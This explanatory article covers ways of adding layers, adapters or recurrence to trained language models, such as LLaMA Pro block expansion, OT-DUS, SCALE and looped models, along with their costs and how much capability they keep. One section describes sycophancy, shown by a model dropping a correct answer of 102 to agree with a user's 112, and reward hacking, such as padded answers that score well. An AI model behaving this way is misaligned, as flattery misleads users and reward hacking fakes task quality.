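# Adding layers to trained language models: methods, costs, retained capabilities and the removal of preference-tuning habits

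## What is a retrofit, and what has a finished model already been trained to do?

A retrofit is a change to the architecture of a trained language model, plus any further training the changed model needs. The change may add layers, run some existing layers several times in a loop, replace the attention mechanism, or attach a small module. Nearly every retrofit includes continued training, which means training an existing model further on new data. Developers also use continued training on models whose architecture they leave unchanged.

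A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. A retrofit starts with everything that earlier training put into those weights, including unwanted habits.

### Blocks and the residual stream

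Most large language models are transformers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues proposed the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It used one stack of blocks, which many papers call layers, to encode the source sentence and another to generate the translation. Models such as GPT-3 keep only the generating stack. They look up a vector for each token, pass the vectors through the blocks, and convert the final vectors into next-token probabilities. GPT-3 has 96 blocks, compared with six in each stack of the 2017 model.

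A block has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, compares queries with keys, and uses the match to decide how much of each value to bring over:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. In a language model, a mask gives later tokens a weight of zero, so each prediction depends only on earlier tokens. The other part is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. It applies a matrix multiplication, then a simple non-linear function, then a second matrix multiplication.

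Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a "residual stream", a running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds its output to. With $h$ for the stream as it enters a block, and "norm" for a step that rescales a vector to a standard size, the block computes

$$a = h + \text{Attn}(\text{norm}(h)), \qquad h' = a + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(a)).$$

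At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Each layer's output stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

Every block takes in and puts out vectors of the same width (512 numbers in the standard model of Vaswani and colleagues), so a new block of that width fits between any two old ones. Each block adds the outputs of its attention and its MLP to its input. If both outputs are zero in the new block, then $h' = h$, and the rest of the network receives exactly what it received before.

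The argument is older than the transformer. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) asked why very deep image networks had a higher training error than shallower ones. If the layers of a trained shallow network are copied into a deeper one and every added layer is an identity mapping (output equals input), the two networks have the same error, but training failed to find settings that good. The researchers therefore had layers compute $y = F(x) + x$, so that training only has to push $F$ to zero to reach the identity. They trained from scratch and hoped the optimiser would do this. Someone adding a block to a finished model can start it at the identity directly, for instance by initialising its output matrices to zero.

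The position of the normalisation matters a little. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after the addition, as $\text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{Sublayer}(x))$, which rescales the stream even when the sublayer outputs zero. The equations above normalise only the copy of the stream that each part reads, not the stream itself.

A bigger caveat is that when the new block starts adding a vector $v$ to the residual stream, the final result does not simply shift by $v$, or by something simple that depends on $v$. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains that every later MLP and normalisation responds non-linearly to its changed input, and that attention also draws on the other tokens. An inserted block can therefore leave the model's output unchanged at first and still have effects that are hard to predict after a week of training, even if the old weights stay frozen.

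### What the training stages put into the weights

The Allen Institute for AI has published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its Olmo 3 models, so they are a convenient example of the usual training sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining stage in which the model learns to predict the next token, using a collection of up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar text. A shorter "midtraining" run of 100 billion tokens then adds higher-quality material for mathematics, code and question answering. Another run extends the length of text the model can handle, which completes the base model.

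A base model continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some facts about the calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, also names Bush, but it treats the prompt as a question, giving his dates in office and then stopping.

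Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces most of that difference. It keeps the next-token objective but trains on prompts paired with written responses, so the model learns the question-and-answer format. The boundary with pretraining is blurry. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in midtraining, so their "base" model had already been trained on a fair amount of assistant-style writing.

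SFT offers one response to imitate. Preference tuning compares responses and pushes the model towards the better one and away from the worse. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare or rank answers to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons: a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, its prediction of how much people would like the answer. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) writes the objective out in the common form:

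$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $r$ is the reward model's score. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, usually the SFT model. The second term penalizes drift from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

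KL divergence, the quantity in the penalty, measures how far one probability distribution $P$ has moved from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two models' predictions agree everywhere and grows as they differ. If the old model gave two candidate tokens an even chance and the new one gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Work on retrofits often uses KL divergence because it measures how closely the new model still behaves like the original.

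Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The preferences need not come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, for one part of Olmo 3's DPO data, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. According to Lambert, preference training mainly changes style: tone, warmth, formatting, and which kinds of answer to avoid. It also improves capabilities, but by less.

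The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the score comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. This stage raises performance in domains with such checks and encourages long written reasoning before the answer. It used to take little compute. Lambert estimates that it used about 5% of the total for DeepSeek R1, the model that made the method famous, and expects the share to keep growing.

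Developers do not always keep to this order, and the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that they merge, interleave and repeat the stages. Each stage normally updates the same weights as the one before, so a finished model has no separate component for manners that an engineer could remove. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the later stages change a model. *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* proposed that nearly all knowledge and capability comes from pretraining, and that later training mostly selects a format for talking to users. If so, bad habits from the later stages might be easy to remove. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong for current models, since reinforcement learning can now teach a base model to reason at length and score higher across a suite of tests. He still attributes most of a final model's potential to the base model.

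### Two unwanted habits

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, potentially even when those beliefs are wrong. For example, a model correctly answers that 17 times 6 is 102, but when the user replies "I think it's 112", it apologises and switches to 112. Sycophancy can also mean siding with the user's professed politics or reassuring someone who has plainly behaved badly, and a model may show one of these forms much more than another. Many researchers have blamed preference tuning for sycophancy, but Yang and colleagues trace it mainly to earlier stages of training.

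Reward hacking means scoring well on the training reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It can happen because a reward model only approximates human judgement. For example, if the longer answer in its training pairs was often also the better one, a reward model may score long answers slightly too high. Reinforcement learning will then train the language model to pad its answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes bad cases in which a model that exploits such flaws ends up producing nonsensical text with a high score. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which limits how far the model can move from its starting point but does not distinguish real improvements from reward hacking.

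Flattery and reward hacking overlap but are not the same. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model will learn to score agreement highly, and flattery becomes one way to hack the reward. But a model could also learn flattery by imitating text, with no reward involved.

### Three kinds of change that share a name

"Retrofit" covers engineering projects with rather different aims, and they put the original model at risk in different ways.

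Some retrofits add capacity to make room for more knowledge or skill. Depth up-scaling makes a model deeper by duplicating some of its layers and then continuing training, while block expansion inserts new blocks that contribute nothing at first. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (Cao, Wang and Aletras, 2025), for example, inserts 16 layers into the upper half of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, which brings it to 11.5 billion parameters. Other methods widen the layers or add experts, which are parallel MLPs, only a few of which run for any given token.

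A retrofit can also change how computation flows through a model, which need not make the model bigger. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish and colleagues (2025) turn a pretrained model into a looped one by running a group of consecutive layers several times with the same weights, so that the model spends more computation on each token. Replacing the attention mechanism with a more efficient one is another retrofit of this kind. These changes lack the easy starting point of an inserted block that outputs zero and so leaves the original function intact. Looped layers receive their own output as input, which never happened in the original training, so *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) treats preserving the original function as a central problem.

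The smallest retrofits steer behaviour. An adapter is a small trainable module added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. LoRA, the most common kind, leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A steering vector, a fixed direction added to the residual stream while the model runs, is lighter still. People also use it to steer behaviour, but it only marginally counts as a retrofit because it needs no new training of the weights.

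### Why not train a new model?

The main reason to add layers or a loop to a trained model is to avoid paying to train the base model again. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that making Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, or \$2.75 million at \$2 per processor-hour. The base model took about 47 of those days. The estimate is for running a recipe that the team had already worked out on smaller models, and the resulting 32-billion-parameter model is less than a tenth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

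Meta has released the weights of Llama 3.1 but not the text it used for pretraining, so even with enough money, an outsider could not repeat that training and would have to build on the weights.

Building on finished models raises two questions. The first is whether the model keeps its old abilities. Training on new data changes weights that those abilities also depend on, and the new objective does not protect the abilities unless someone designs it to. This loss of abilities is called catastrophic forgetting, and it is why many depth up-scaling methods train only the new layers. The second question is whether the model can lose what it should not have learned, such as a readiness to abandon 102 for 112.

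These goals conflict. The usual protections against forgetting (frozen weights, new blocks that initially leave the output unchanged, a KL term that ties the new model to the old) all work by keeping the model close to what it was. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) credits such a KL term with preserving "the behavior of the original pretrained model" during conversion to a loop. But if the original model is an assistant that flatters its users, a new model with zero divergence from it will flatter them exactly as before. Removing the habit requires changing the model's predictions, ideally a lot on prompts where the habit appears and very little on others. A KL term applied evenly to all prompts doesn't make this distinction, so developers have to make it through their choice of data, reward or which part of the network to change.

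## How are new layers added without changing what the model computes?

The best-known method is block expansion. Wu, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA Pro*, used it to teach Meta's LLaMA2-7B more programming and mathematics. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Split the model's 32 blocks into eight groups of four and copy the last block of each group.
2. In each copy, set two matrices to zero: the output matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the MLP.
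3. Insert each copy directly after its original, which makes 40 blocks and 8.3 billion parameters.
4. Freeze the original blocks and train only the eight new ones, about a billion parameters, on 80 billion tokens of Python code and mathematical text.

With those two matrices at zero, each new block starts as an identity, so the 40-block model makes exactly the same predictions as the 32-block one. (It helps that LLaMA blocks have no bias terms, constants that a layer adds whatever its input is. A non-zero bias would leak into the stream.)

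### Why a block that outputs zero can still learn

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the error would change if the weight moved slightly. A weight whose gradient is zero stays where it is. A one-number version of the new block shows which gradients are zero at the start:

$$y = x + W\,g(x), \qquad g(x) = a\,x$$

Here $W$ stands for the zeroed output matrix and $a$ for the copied weights that come before it. Take $x = 2$, $a = 0.5$ and $W = 0$, so that $y = 2$, the same as the input. Suppose the correct output is 3 and the error is $L = \tfrac12 (y-3)^2$. Then

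$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = (y-3)\,a x = (-1)(1) = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (y-3)\,W x = (-1)(0)(2) = 0.$$

With a step size of 0.1, the first update moves $W$ to 0.1 and leaves $a$ unchanged. The output is now 2.1 and the gradient on $a$ is $(-0.9)(0.1)(2) = -0.18$, so both weights change from the second update on. If $a$ had also started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither weight would ever change. The inner weights must therefore start at nonzero values, and copying them from a neighbouring block is a convenient way to do this.

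It also matters where the zero goes. An earlier recipe, from Shen and colleagues in 2022, zeroed the scale weights of the normalisation step, so that the attention and the MLP received zeros as input. The new block is an identity in this case too, but Wu and colleagues show that the trick fails in LLaMA, whose MLP is gated, meaning that it multiplies two versions of its input together:

$$\text{FFN}(t) = \big(\text{SiLU}(tW_1) \otimes tW_2\big)\,W_3, \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

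The symbol $\otimes$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\sigma$ is a smooth function that runs from 0 to 1. When $t$ is small, both factors are proportional to $t$, so their product shrinks like $t^2$. If all the weights are 1, an input of 0.01 gives an output of about 0.00005. At $t = 0$ the slope is exactly zero, so no gradient reaches the normalisation weights. $W_1$ and $W_2$ multiply an input of zero and $W_3$ multiplies a product of zero, so the three matrices get no gradient either and the MLP stays unchanged for the whole run.

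An ungated MLP avoids the problem if its non-linear function has a nonzero slope at zero. Attention also avoids it, because its output is roughly proportional to its input when the input is close to zero. The problem is specific to gated MLPs, which most current open models use.

### Copying layers without the zeros

Plain duplication is simpler, but it immediately changes what the model computes. The 2023 SOLAR recipe turns a 32-layer model into a 48-layer one by running layers 1 to 24 and then layers 9 to 32. The second copy of layer 9 receives the output of layer 24, which never happened in the original training.

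Cao and colleagues measured the damage as perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step (lower is better). Before any further training, SOLAR-style duplication raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B from 7.33 to 9.01 and that of Llama-3.2-1B from 11.57 to 16.64. Block expansion did not change either model's perplexity.

SOLAR then trains all the layers to repair the model. After training on 1.5 billion tokens of educational web text, the SOLAR-style version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for the ordinary 8B model trained on the same text. The SOLAR-style version scored lower despite its 3.5 billion extra parameters, although 1.5 billion tokens is a short run and a longer one might have closed the gap.

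Duplicating layers can disrupt a model less if the layers are chosen carefully. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes how KT, the South Korean telecom company, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers from scratch and then expanded it to 48. KT used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, to compare the residual stream before and after each layer. Layers 7 to 29 scored close to 1, so KT duplicated layers from that range, assuming that a layer that barely changes the stream's direction can run again without much harm.

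Before any further training, the enlarged model scored 52.1% on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), compared with 51.9% for the original. Its scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on two Korean benchmarks also changed by less than a point. Its score on GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school word problems, fell from 14.5% to 12.9%. After 100 billion more tokens of training, it scored 62.6% on MMLU, 49.2% on GSM8K and 47.7% on the Korean exam benchmark KMMLU, up from 29.4%. KT has no control run that trains the 32-layer model on the same data, so it is unclear how much the extra layers contributed.

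KT's result looks much better than the SOLAR-style one, but the two groups measured different things. Multiple-choice accuracy is a coarse measure because a model can keep the same score while its probabilities shift a good deal. The drop in GSM8K suggests that what the model computes did change. Using similar layers preserves the model's function approximately, while zeroing matrices preserves it exactly.

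Preserving the model's computation exactly at the start may matter less in the end than one would expect. Cao and colleagues also tested LESA, a method in which a small auxiliary network predicts the weights of each new layer from those of its neighbours. On Llama-3.2-1B, LESA gave a perplexity of 871.5 right after insertion. After the same 1.5 billion tokens, however, the LESA model averaged 51.5% on the benchmarks, ahead of block expansion at 50.6%. LESA trains only the new layers, so training could correct the weights that caused the high perplexity while leaving the original layers intact. SOLAR does not protect the original weights in this way, because it updates them while they are receiving unfamiliar input.

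### Better copies and cheaper blocks

Cao and colleagues designed their own method, OT-DUS, to give each new layer better inner weights. They object to averaging two neighbouring layers because the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Suppose one layer has two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the next layer has the same two neurons in reverse order. Averaging by position gives both neurons in the new layer the weights (0.5, 0.5), so they are no longer distinct.

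OT-DUS matches the neurons first. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. If $C_{ij}$ is the distance between the weights of neuron $i$ in the first layer and neuron $j$ in the second, the method looks for a table of non-negative matching weights $T$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

while every neuron gets the same total weight. It then reorders the first layer's matrix by $T$, averages the result with the second layer's matrix, and goes on to the next matrix, carrying the reordering along so that the connections still line up. At the end it sets the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix to zero, as in block expansion. The new layers go between the layers in the upper half of the model.

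On Llama-3.1-8B, OT-DUS averaged 68.84%, against 68.52% for block expansion. The ablations suggest that the matching contributed little to this gain, since plain copies with zeroed outputs scored 68.82%. OT-DUS dropped to 68.39% when the new layers went in the lower half, so placement mattered more. Most of the advantage over Wu and colleagues' recipe, which spreads new blocks evenly, therefore seems to come from placing the layers higher. On the 1B model, the matching helped somewhat more (51.97% against 51.67%).

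The same ablations separate the effect of zeroing the outputs from that of copying the weights. On the 8B model, zeroing the outputs raised the average from 67.1% to 68.4% with random inner weights, and from 68.6% to 68.8% with copied weights. Zeroing helps most when the new layer would otherwise add noise to the stream. For averaged layers on the 1B model, the score with zeros was slightly lower, but the difference was smaller than the spread between runs.

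All of these methods duplicate the MLP, which holds most of a block's parameters. *MIDUS* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the MLP in the new blocks with a memory layer, which is a table of keys and values. The layer compares a query vector with the keys, picks the few that match best and outputs a weighted average of their values.

Comparing a query with thousands of keys would be slow, so MIDUS splits the query in two and compares each half with 64 shorter keys. Every pairing of a first-half key with a second-half key counts as one slot, so 128 comparisons cover 4,096 slots. Each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) searches its own keys, retrieves the values for four slots from a shared table and converts the result with its own small matrix. The values start at zero, so each new block initially returns its input unchanged. They still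 get a gradient from the first step, as $W$ did in the example above.

Kim and colleagues' method, MIDUS, trains 0.42 billion parameters, while OT-DUS trains 3.49 billion. With Llama-3.1-8B and the same web text, they report an average score of 68.98% for MIDUS and 68.87% for OT-DUS. Reaching nearly the same score with about an eighth of the trainable parameters raises doubt about whether the added MLPs contributed much in these short runs.

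A second experiment used 1.1 billion tokens of mathematical text. MIDUS reached 48.9% on GSM8K and OT-DUS 49.4%, while the 8B model with all its weights trained on the same text reached 35.3%. The new blocks may have learned more mathematics, or full training may have damaged skills the model already had. We can't tell which happened because the table has no row for the untouched model. The web-text comparisons also lack one, since their "base" row is a model that has been through continued training.

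### What survives once training starts

Zeroed matrices guarantee the model's function only until the first update. After that, even frozen blocks receive a changed stream.

In the original LLaMA Pro run, things went well. The score on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, rose from 13.1% to 28.7%, and MMLU rose by a point. Code Llama, for which Meta trained all of LLaMA2-7B's weights on 500 billion tokens, did better on HumanEval at 33.5%, but its MMLU score fell from 46.9% to 31.1%. (It also saw six times as many tokens, so this is not a clean test of freezing.)

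Wu and colleagues also had the expanded model answer general questions, then checked how the original model would have ranked each token the expanded model chose. The original would have ranked that token first in 92.6% of cases and outside its top three in only 0.7%. Perplexity on ordinary English passages got slightly worse, going from 3.39 to 3.46 on one version of the test, even though MMLU rose. MMLU is an imperfect measure of retention in this run because the model may have learned some of the answers from scientific papers in its training text.

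Other training data gave less favorable results. The table below shows scores before and after training with block expansion and with ADEPT, a selective variant. MedQA consists of medical exam questions, and the Unfair-ToS task is to classify unfair clauses in terms of service.

| Method and starting model | New text | Score in the new domain | MMLU | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block expansion, LLaMA2-7B | Code and mathematics | HumanEval 13.1 → 28.7 | 46.9 → 47.9 | Wu and colleagues |
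| Block expansion, Mistral-7B | Code and mathematics | GSM8K 39.2 → 50.6 | 62.7 → 60.6 | Wu and colleagues |
| Block expansion, LLaMA2-7B | Law | Unfair-ToS 75.1 (no starting score) | 46.9 → 41.7 | Wu and colleagues |
| Block expansion, Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics | GSM8K 57.6 → 60.0 | 62.6 → 61.5 | Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPT* |
| Block expansion, Qwen3-1.7B | Medicine | MedQA 48.4 → 50.4 | 62.6 → 59.8 | Zhang and colleagues |
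| ADEPT, Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics | GSM8K 57.6 → 70.5 | 62.6 → 62.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| ADEPT, Qwen3-1.7B | Medicine | MedQA 48.4 → 50.8 | 62.6 → 62.8 | Zhang and colleagues |

In Wu and colleagues' law experiment, freezing the old blocks reduced forgetting but didn't prevent it. The average score on five general benchmarks fell from 58.3% to 56.7% with the old blocks frozen, and to 55.0% when all the weights were trained on the same legal text. The loss on MMLU was larger, at five points, which is hard to square with their statement that all the expanded models effectively preserved the original's general abilities.

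The law experiment also shows that training can badly damage a model even when its new blocks start as identities. When Wu and colleagues put all eight new blocks at the bottom of the model, the general average fell to 29.4% and the law score to 0.8%, presumably because errors near the bottom disturb every layer above. With all eight at the top, general scores held up but the law score reached only 61.0%, compared with 75.1% when the blocks were spread out.

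Cao and colleagues found a much smaller difference between low and high positions, and high positions did better. They interleaved new layers with old ones instead of stacking them at one end, and trained on a fraction of the tokens. The two experiments don't support a general rule about placement, except perhaps that a stack of new blocks shouldn't go at the very bottom.

In ADEPT, Zhang and colleagues decide where to add layers by skipping each layer of the original model in turn and measuring how much the prediction error rises on a general set of texts. In the Qwen3 models and LLaMA3-8B, the layers that matter most for general ability are mainly the early ones. ADEPT copies the layers that matter least, sets the copies' outputs to zero, and then trains the copies.

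It also splits each copy into units, such as one attention matrix or one part of the MLP, and trains them at different speeds:

$$\text{lr}_U = 2\,(1 - I_U)\,\text{lr}_{\text{base}}$$

The learning rate $\text{lr}_U$ is the step size for unit $U$, and $I_U$ is the unit's estimated importance for general ability, calculated by multiplying each weight by its gradient and averaging over the unit. A unit with importance 0.9 is trained at a fifth of the base rate, and one with importance 0.1 at 1.8 times that rate.

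This formula initially gives every unit in a fresh copy the same score. The output matrices are zero and all the other weights have zero gradients, so the product is always zero, and every unit should start at double the base rate. ADEPT recomputes the scores during training, but they can begin to differ only once the copy has started to contribute.

The results on Qwen3-1.7B are the best in the table, with a 13-point gain on GSM8K and no loss on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues also tested replay, which mixes general text into the training data. Replay reached only 54.7% on GSM8K, below the untouched model, and lost about two points on MMLU. The models are small and the benchmarks narrow, and comparisons like this depend heavily on how the baselines are tuned. Still, the result fits Cao and colleagues' finding that new layers do better in the upper half of the model, away from the layers that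 general ability depends on most.

### Adapters, gates and experts

Smaller additions also start at zero. LoRA adds a correction $BA$ to a frozen matrix $W$, usually with $A$ set to random values and $B$ to zero, so the correction initially leaves the model's output unchanged. Training changes $B$ first, and $A$ begins to change once $B$ is no longer zero. After training, a developer can add $BA$ into $W$ and run the model at its original size.

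The bottleneck adapter, which Houlsby and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a tiny MLP with its own residual connection. It might narrow a stream of 4,096 numbers to 64, apply a non-linear function and widen the result back to 4,096, which takes about 524,000 weights. At the start of training, it adds zero or close to zero to the stream. Because of the non-linear function, it cannot be merged into an existing matrix as LoRA can, so it has to stay in the model as an extra step.

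Two experiments gave conflicting results on whether LoRA forgets less than block expansion. In their law experiment, Wu and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 1,024, which trained about as many parameters as eight new blocks. LoRA kept MMLU at 44.3%, better than block expansion, but scored only 65.3% on law. They conclude that LoRA preserves general ability but struggles to learn a new domain. In Zhang and colleagues' medical experiment, LoRA had the lowest MMLU score of all the methods they tried, 57.3%, and its MedQA score ended below the starting point. LoRA's small size evidently isn't enough by itself to prevent forgetting. Rank, learning rate and data all differed between the two experiments, and either result could come from a poor choice of settings.

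Flamingo, a 2022 model from DeepMind, applied the idea to images. It keeps a language model frozen and inserts new cross-attention layers, in which the text tokens attend to features of a picture. Each new layer multiplies its output by $\tanh(\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is a single trainable number that starts at zero. The model therefore behaves exactly like the original text model at first, and takes in visual information as $\alpha$ moves away from zero. The slope of $\tanh$ at zero is 1, so $\alpha$ gets a gradient from the start, like $W$ in the example.

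A developer can convert a model to a mixture of experts without setting any weights to zero. The developer replaces an MLP with several identical copies, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token and weights their outputs. If the MLP would have output $m$ and the router picks two copies with weights 0.7 and 0.3, the result is $0.7m + 0.3m = m$, whichever copies it picks. The experts then become different during training because they process different tokens.

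This works only if the weights of the chosen experts add up to one. If a router spreads its weight over all the experts but runs only two of them, those two might get weights of 0.2 and 0.1, and the output would shrink to $0.3m$.

Wu and colleagues tried a simplified conversion on their legal data. They kept the last matrix of each MLP, trained a second one beside it and mixed the two outputs with learned weights. The converted model scored 67.3% on the law task and 42.5% on MMLU, so it learned much less than the model with eight added blocks and forgot nearly as much. Because both matrices ran for every token, the experiment provides little evidence about conversions that use a router, whose main advantage is that most of the added parameters are not used for each token.

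### Preservation that lasts through training

None of these methods limits how far the model's outputs can move after training starts. As long as the old weights stay frozen, removing the eight added blocks of LLaMA Pro or switching off an adapter restores the original model exactly. This no longer works if all the weights are trained later, as Wu and colleagues did when they fine-tuned their model to follow instructions.

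A stronger guarantee is possible if the new parts can read from the old ones but cannot write to them. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *SCALE*, do this by making the model wider instead of deeper. They extend the residual stream $X$ with additional entries $X^{up}$ and add three blocks of weights, $W^{12}$, $W^{21}$ and $W^{22}$, to each matrix $W$ in the attention and the MLP. A multiplication that used to give $WX$ now gives two results:

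$$\text{old part} = WX + W^{12}X^{up}, \qquad \text{new part} = W^{21}X + W^{22}X^{up}$$

The new entries can affect the old part only through $W^{12}$. For example, if the blocks are single numbers, with $W = 3$ and $X = 2$, and $W^{12}$ is zero, the old part is 6 whatever $X^{up}$ is. If training moves $W^{12}$ to 0.1 and $X^{up}$ is 5, the old part becomes 6.5. Lee and colleagues therefore set $W^{12}$ to zero and freeze it, so the old part of the stream stays the same throughout training. The blocks $W^{21}$ and $W^{22}$ can start at any values because they write only to the new part.

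One experiment compared freezing $W^{12}$ at zero with block expansion by training Llama-3.2-1B on Korean web text and tracking the stream after the last layer. With block expansion, the stream moved abruptly away from its original direction around step 1,000 and did not recover. With $W^{12}$ frozen at zero, the old part of the stream did not move, and perplexity on English text stayed much lower than with block expansion.

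The size of the difference probably depends on the learning rate. In their Korean comparison, Lee and colleagues trained block expansion at the rate Wu and colleagues had used for LLaMA2. Wu and colleagues used a tenth of that rate for Mistral-7B, and Cao and colleagues used half of it for the 1B model. A lower rate might have reduced the forgetting, but it could not have ruled out forgetting as a frozen zero does.

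Even the frozen version does not keep the model's predictions fixed. A model that gives the same output for every input has learned nothing, so the new part needs some way to affect the result. In SCALE that way is the final step, where the model computes a score for each possible next token:

$$Z = W_{out}X + W_{out}^{up}X^{up}$$

The first term is the original model's score, which never changes, but the new second term can outweigh it. For example, adding 2 to one token's score multiplies its odds relative to any other token by about 7.4. The old computation inside the model remains intact through training, so a developer can still read out the original predictions by dropping the second term.

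The drawback is that the original attention and MLPs, which hold most of the model's skill, cannot use anything the new part has learned, although the new entries can draw on the old ones at every depth. Lee and colleagues write that this version "inherently lacks learning capacity". They can recover some capacity by letting $W^{12}$ train in the upper layers while keeping it at zero in the lower ones. Training it in more layers helps the model learn Korean but makes it lose more English. In their experiments, the loss of English grew steeply with the number of layers where $W^{12}$ was trained, and they derive an upper bound on the change in the model's output that grows exponentially with that number.

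Which matrices they release also matters. When they released $W^{12}$ only in the attention parts of the upper half, English perplexity settled slightly above the original model's value of about 10.4. Releasing it in the MLPs of the same layers did much more damage, which they attribute to the MLP's greater width.

A further version, SCALE-Route, is designed to combine the two. For each token, it compares the scores from the preserved computation with those from the adapted one. If they are similar, it relies mostly on the preserved path, and if they differ, it uses the adapted path. But the scores can differ either because the adapted path has learned some Korean or because it has forgotten some English, and the router uses the adapted path in both cases. Lee and colleagues nevertheless report that SCALE-Route had the best balance of learning and forgetting among the methods they compared.

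## How can a finished model be given recurrence or a new kind of attention?

With block expansion and adapters, the original layers still run once per token, in their original order. Recurrence makes a model reuse its own intermediate results, and sparse attention limits which earlier tokens a layer can attend to. Some of these conversions start out behaving identically to the original model, while others damage it and need further training to repair the damage.

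### Running the middle layers in a loop

To build their looped models in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish and colleagues divide a trained model into a prelude $P$ of early layers, a recurrent block $R$ that runs $r$ times, and a coda $C$ of final layers that produces the prediction:

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \;\text{ for } i = 1,\dots,r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

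Here $x$ is the input text and $s_0$ is random noise. On each pass the block receives its own previous output and $e$, the prelude's output. A new matrix at the front of the block combines the two vectors into one of the usual width. Without $e$, the block would receive only noise on the first pass and have no information about the input. Looping is possible because every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream, so the block's output is at least the right kind of vector to be its input.

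McLeish and colleagues converted TinyLlama, OLMo-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which each have about a billion parameters. From TinyLlama's 22 layers, they used layers 1 to 4 as the prelude, 11 to 18 as the looped block and 19 to 22 as the coda. They discarded the other six, which left about 73% of the parameters. Discarding layers reduces the compute needed to run the looped model, but the total is still high. Four loops run 40 layers, and 32 loops run 264.

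At each training step, they draw the number of loops at random around a chosen mean, so the model has to work at several depths. Gradients go back through at most the last eight passes, which saves memory. They raise the mean as training proceeds. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B, steadily raising the mean to 32 lowered the validation loss slightly for the same number of training steps, and much more for the same amount of computation.

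Reusing trained weights saved a lot of training. After 120 billion tokens, a looped model built from Llama layers still had a clearly lower loss than one started from random weights. McLeish and colleagues extrapolated the two loss curves and estimated that they would not meet before about 950 billion tokens.

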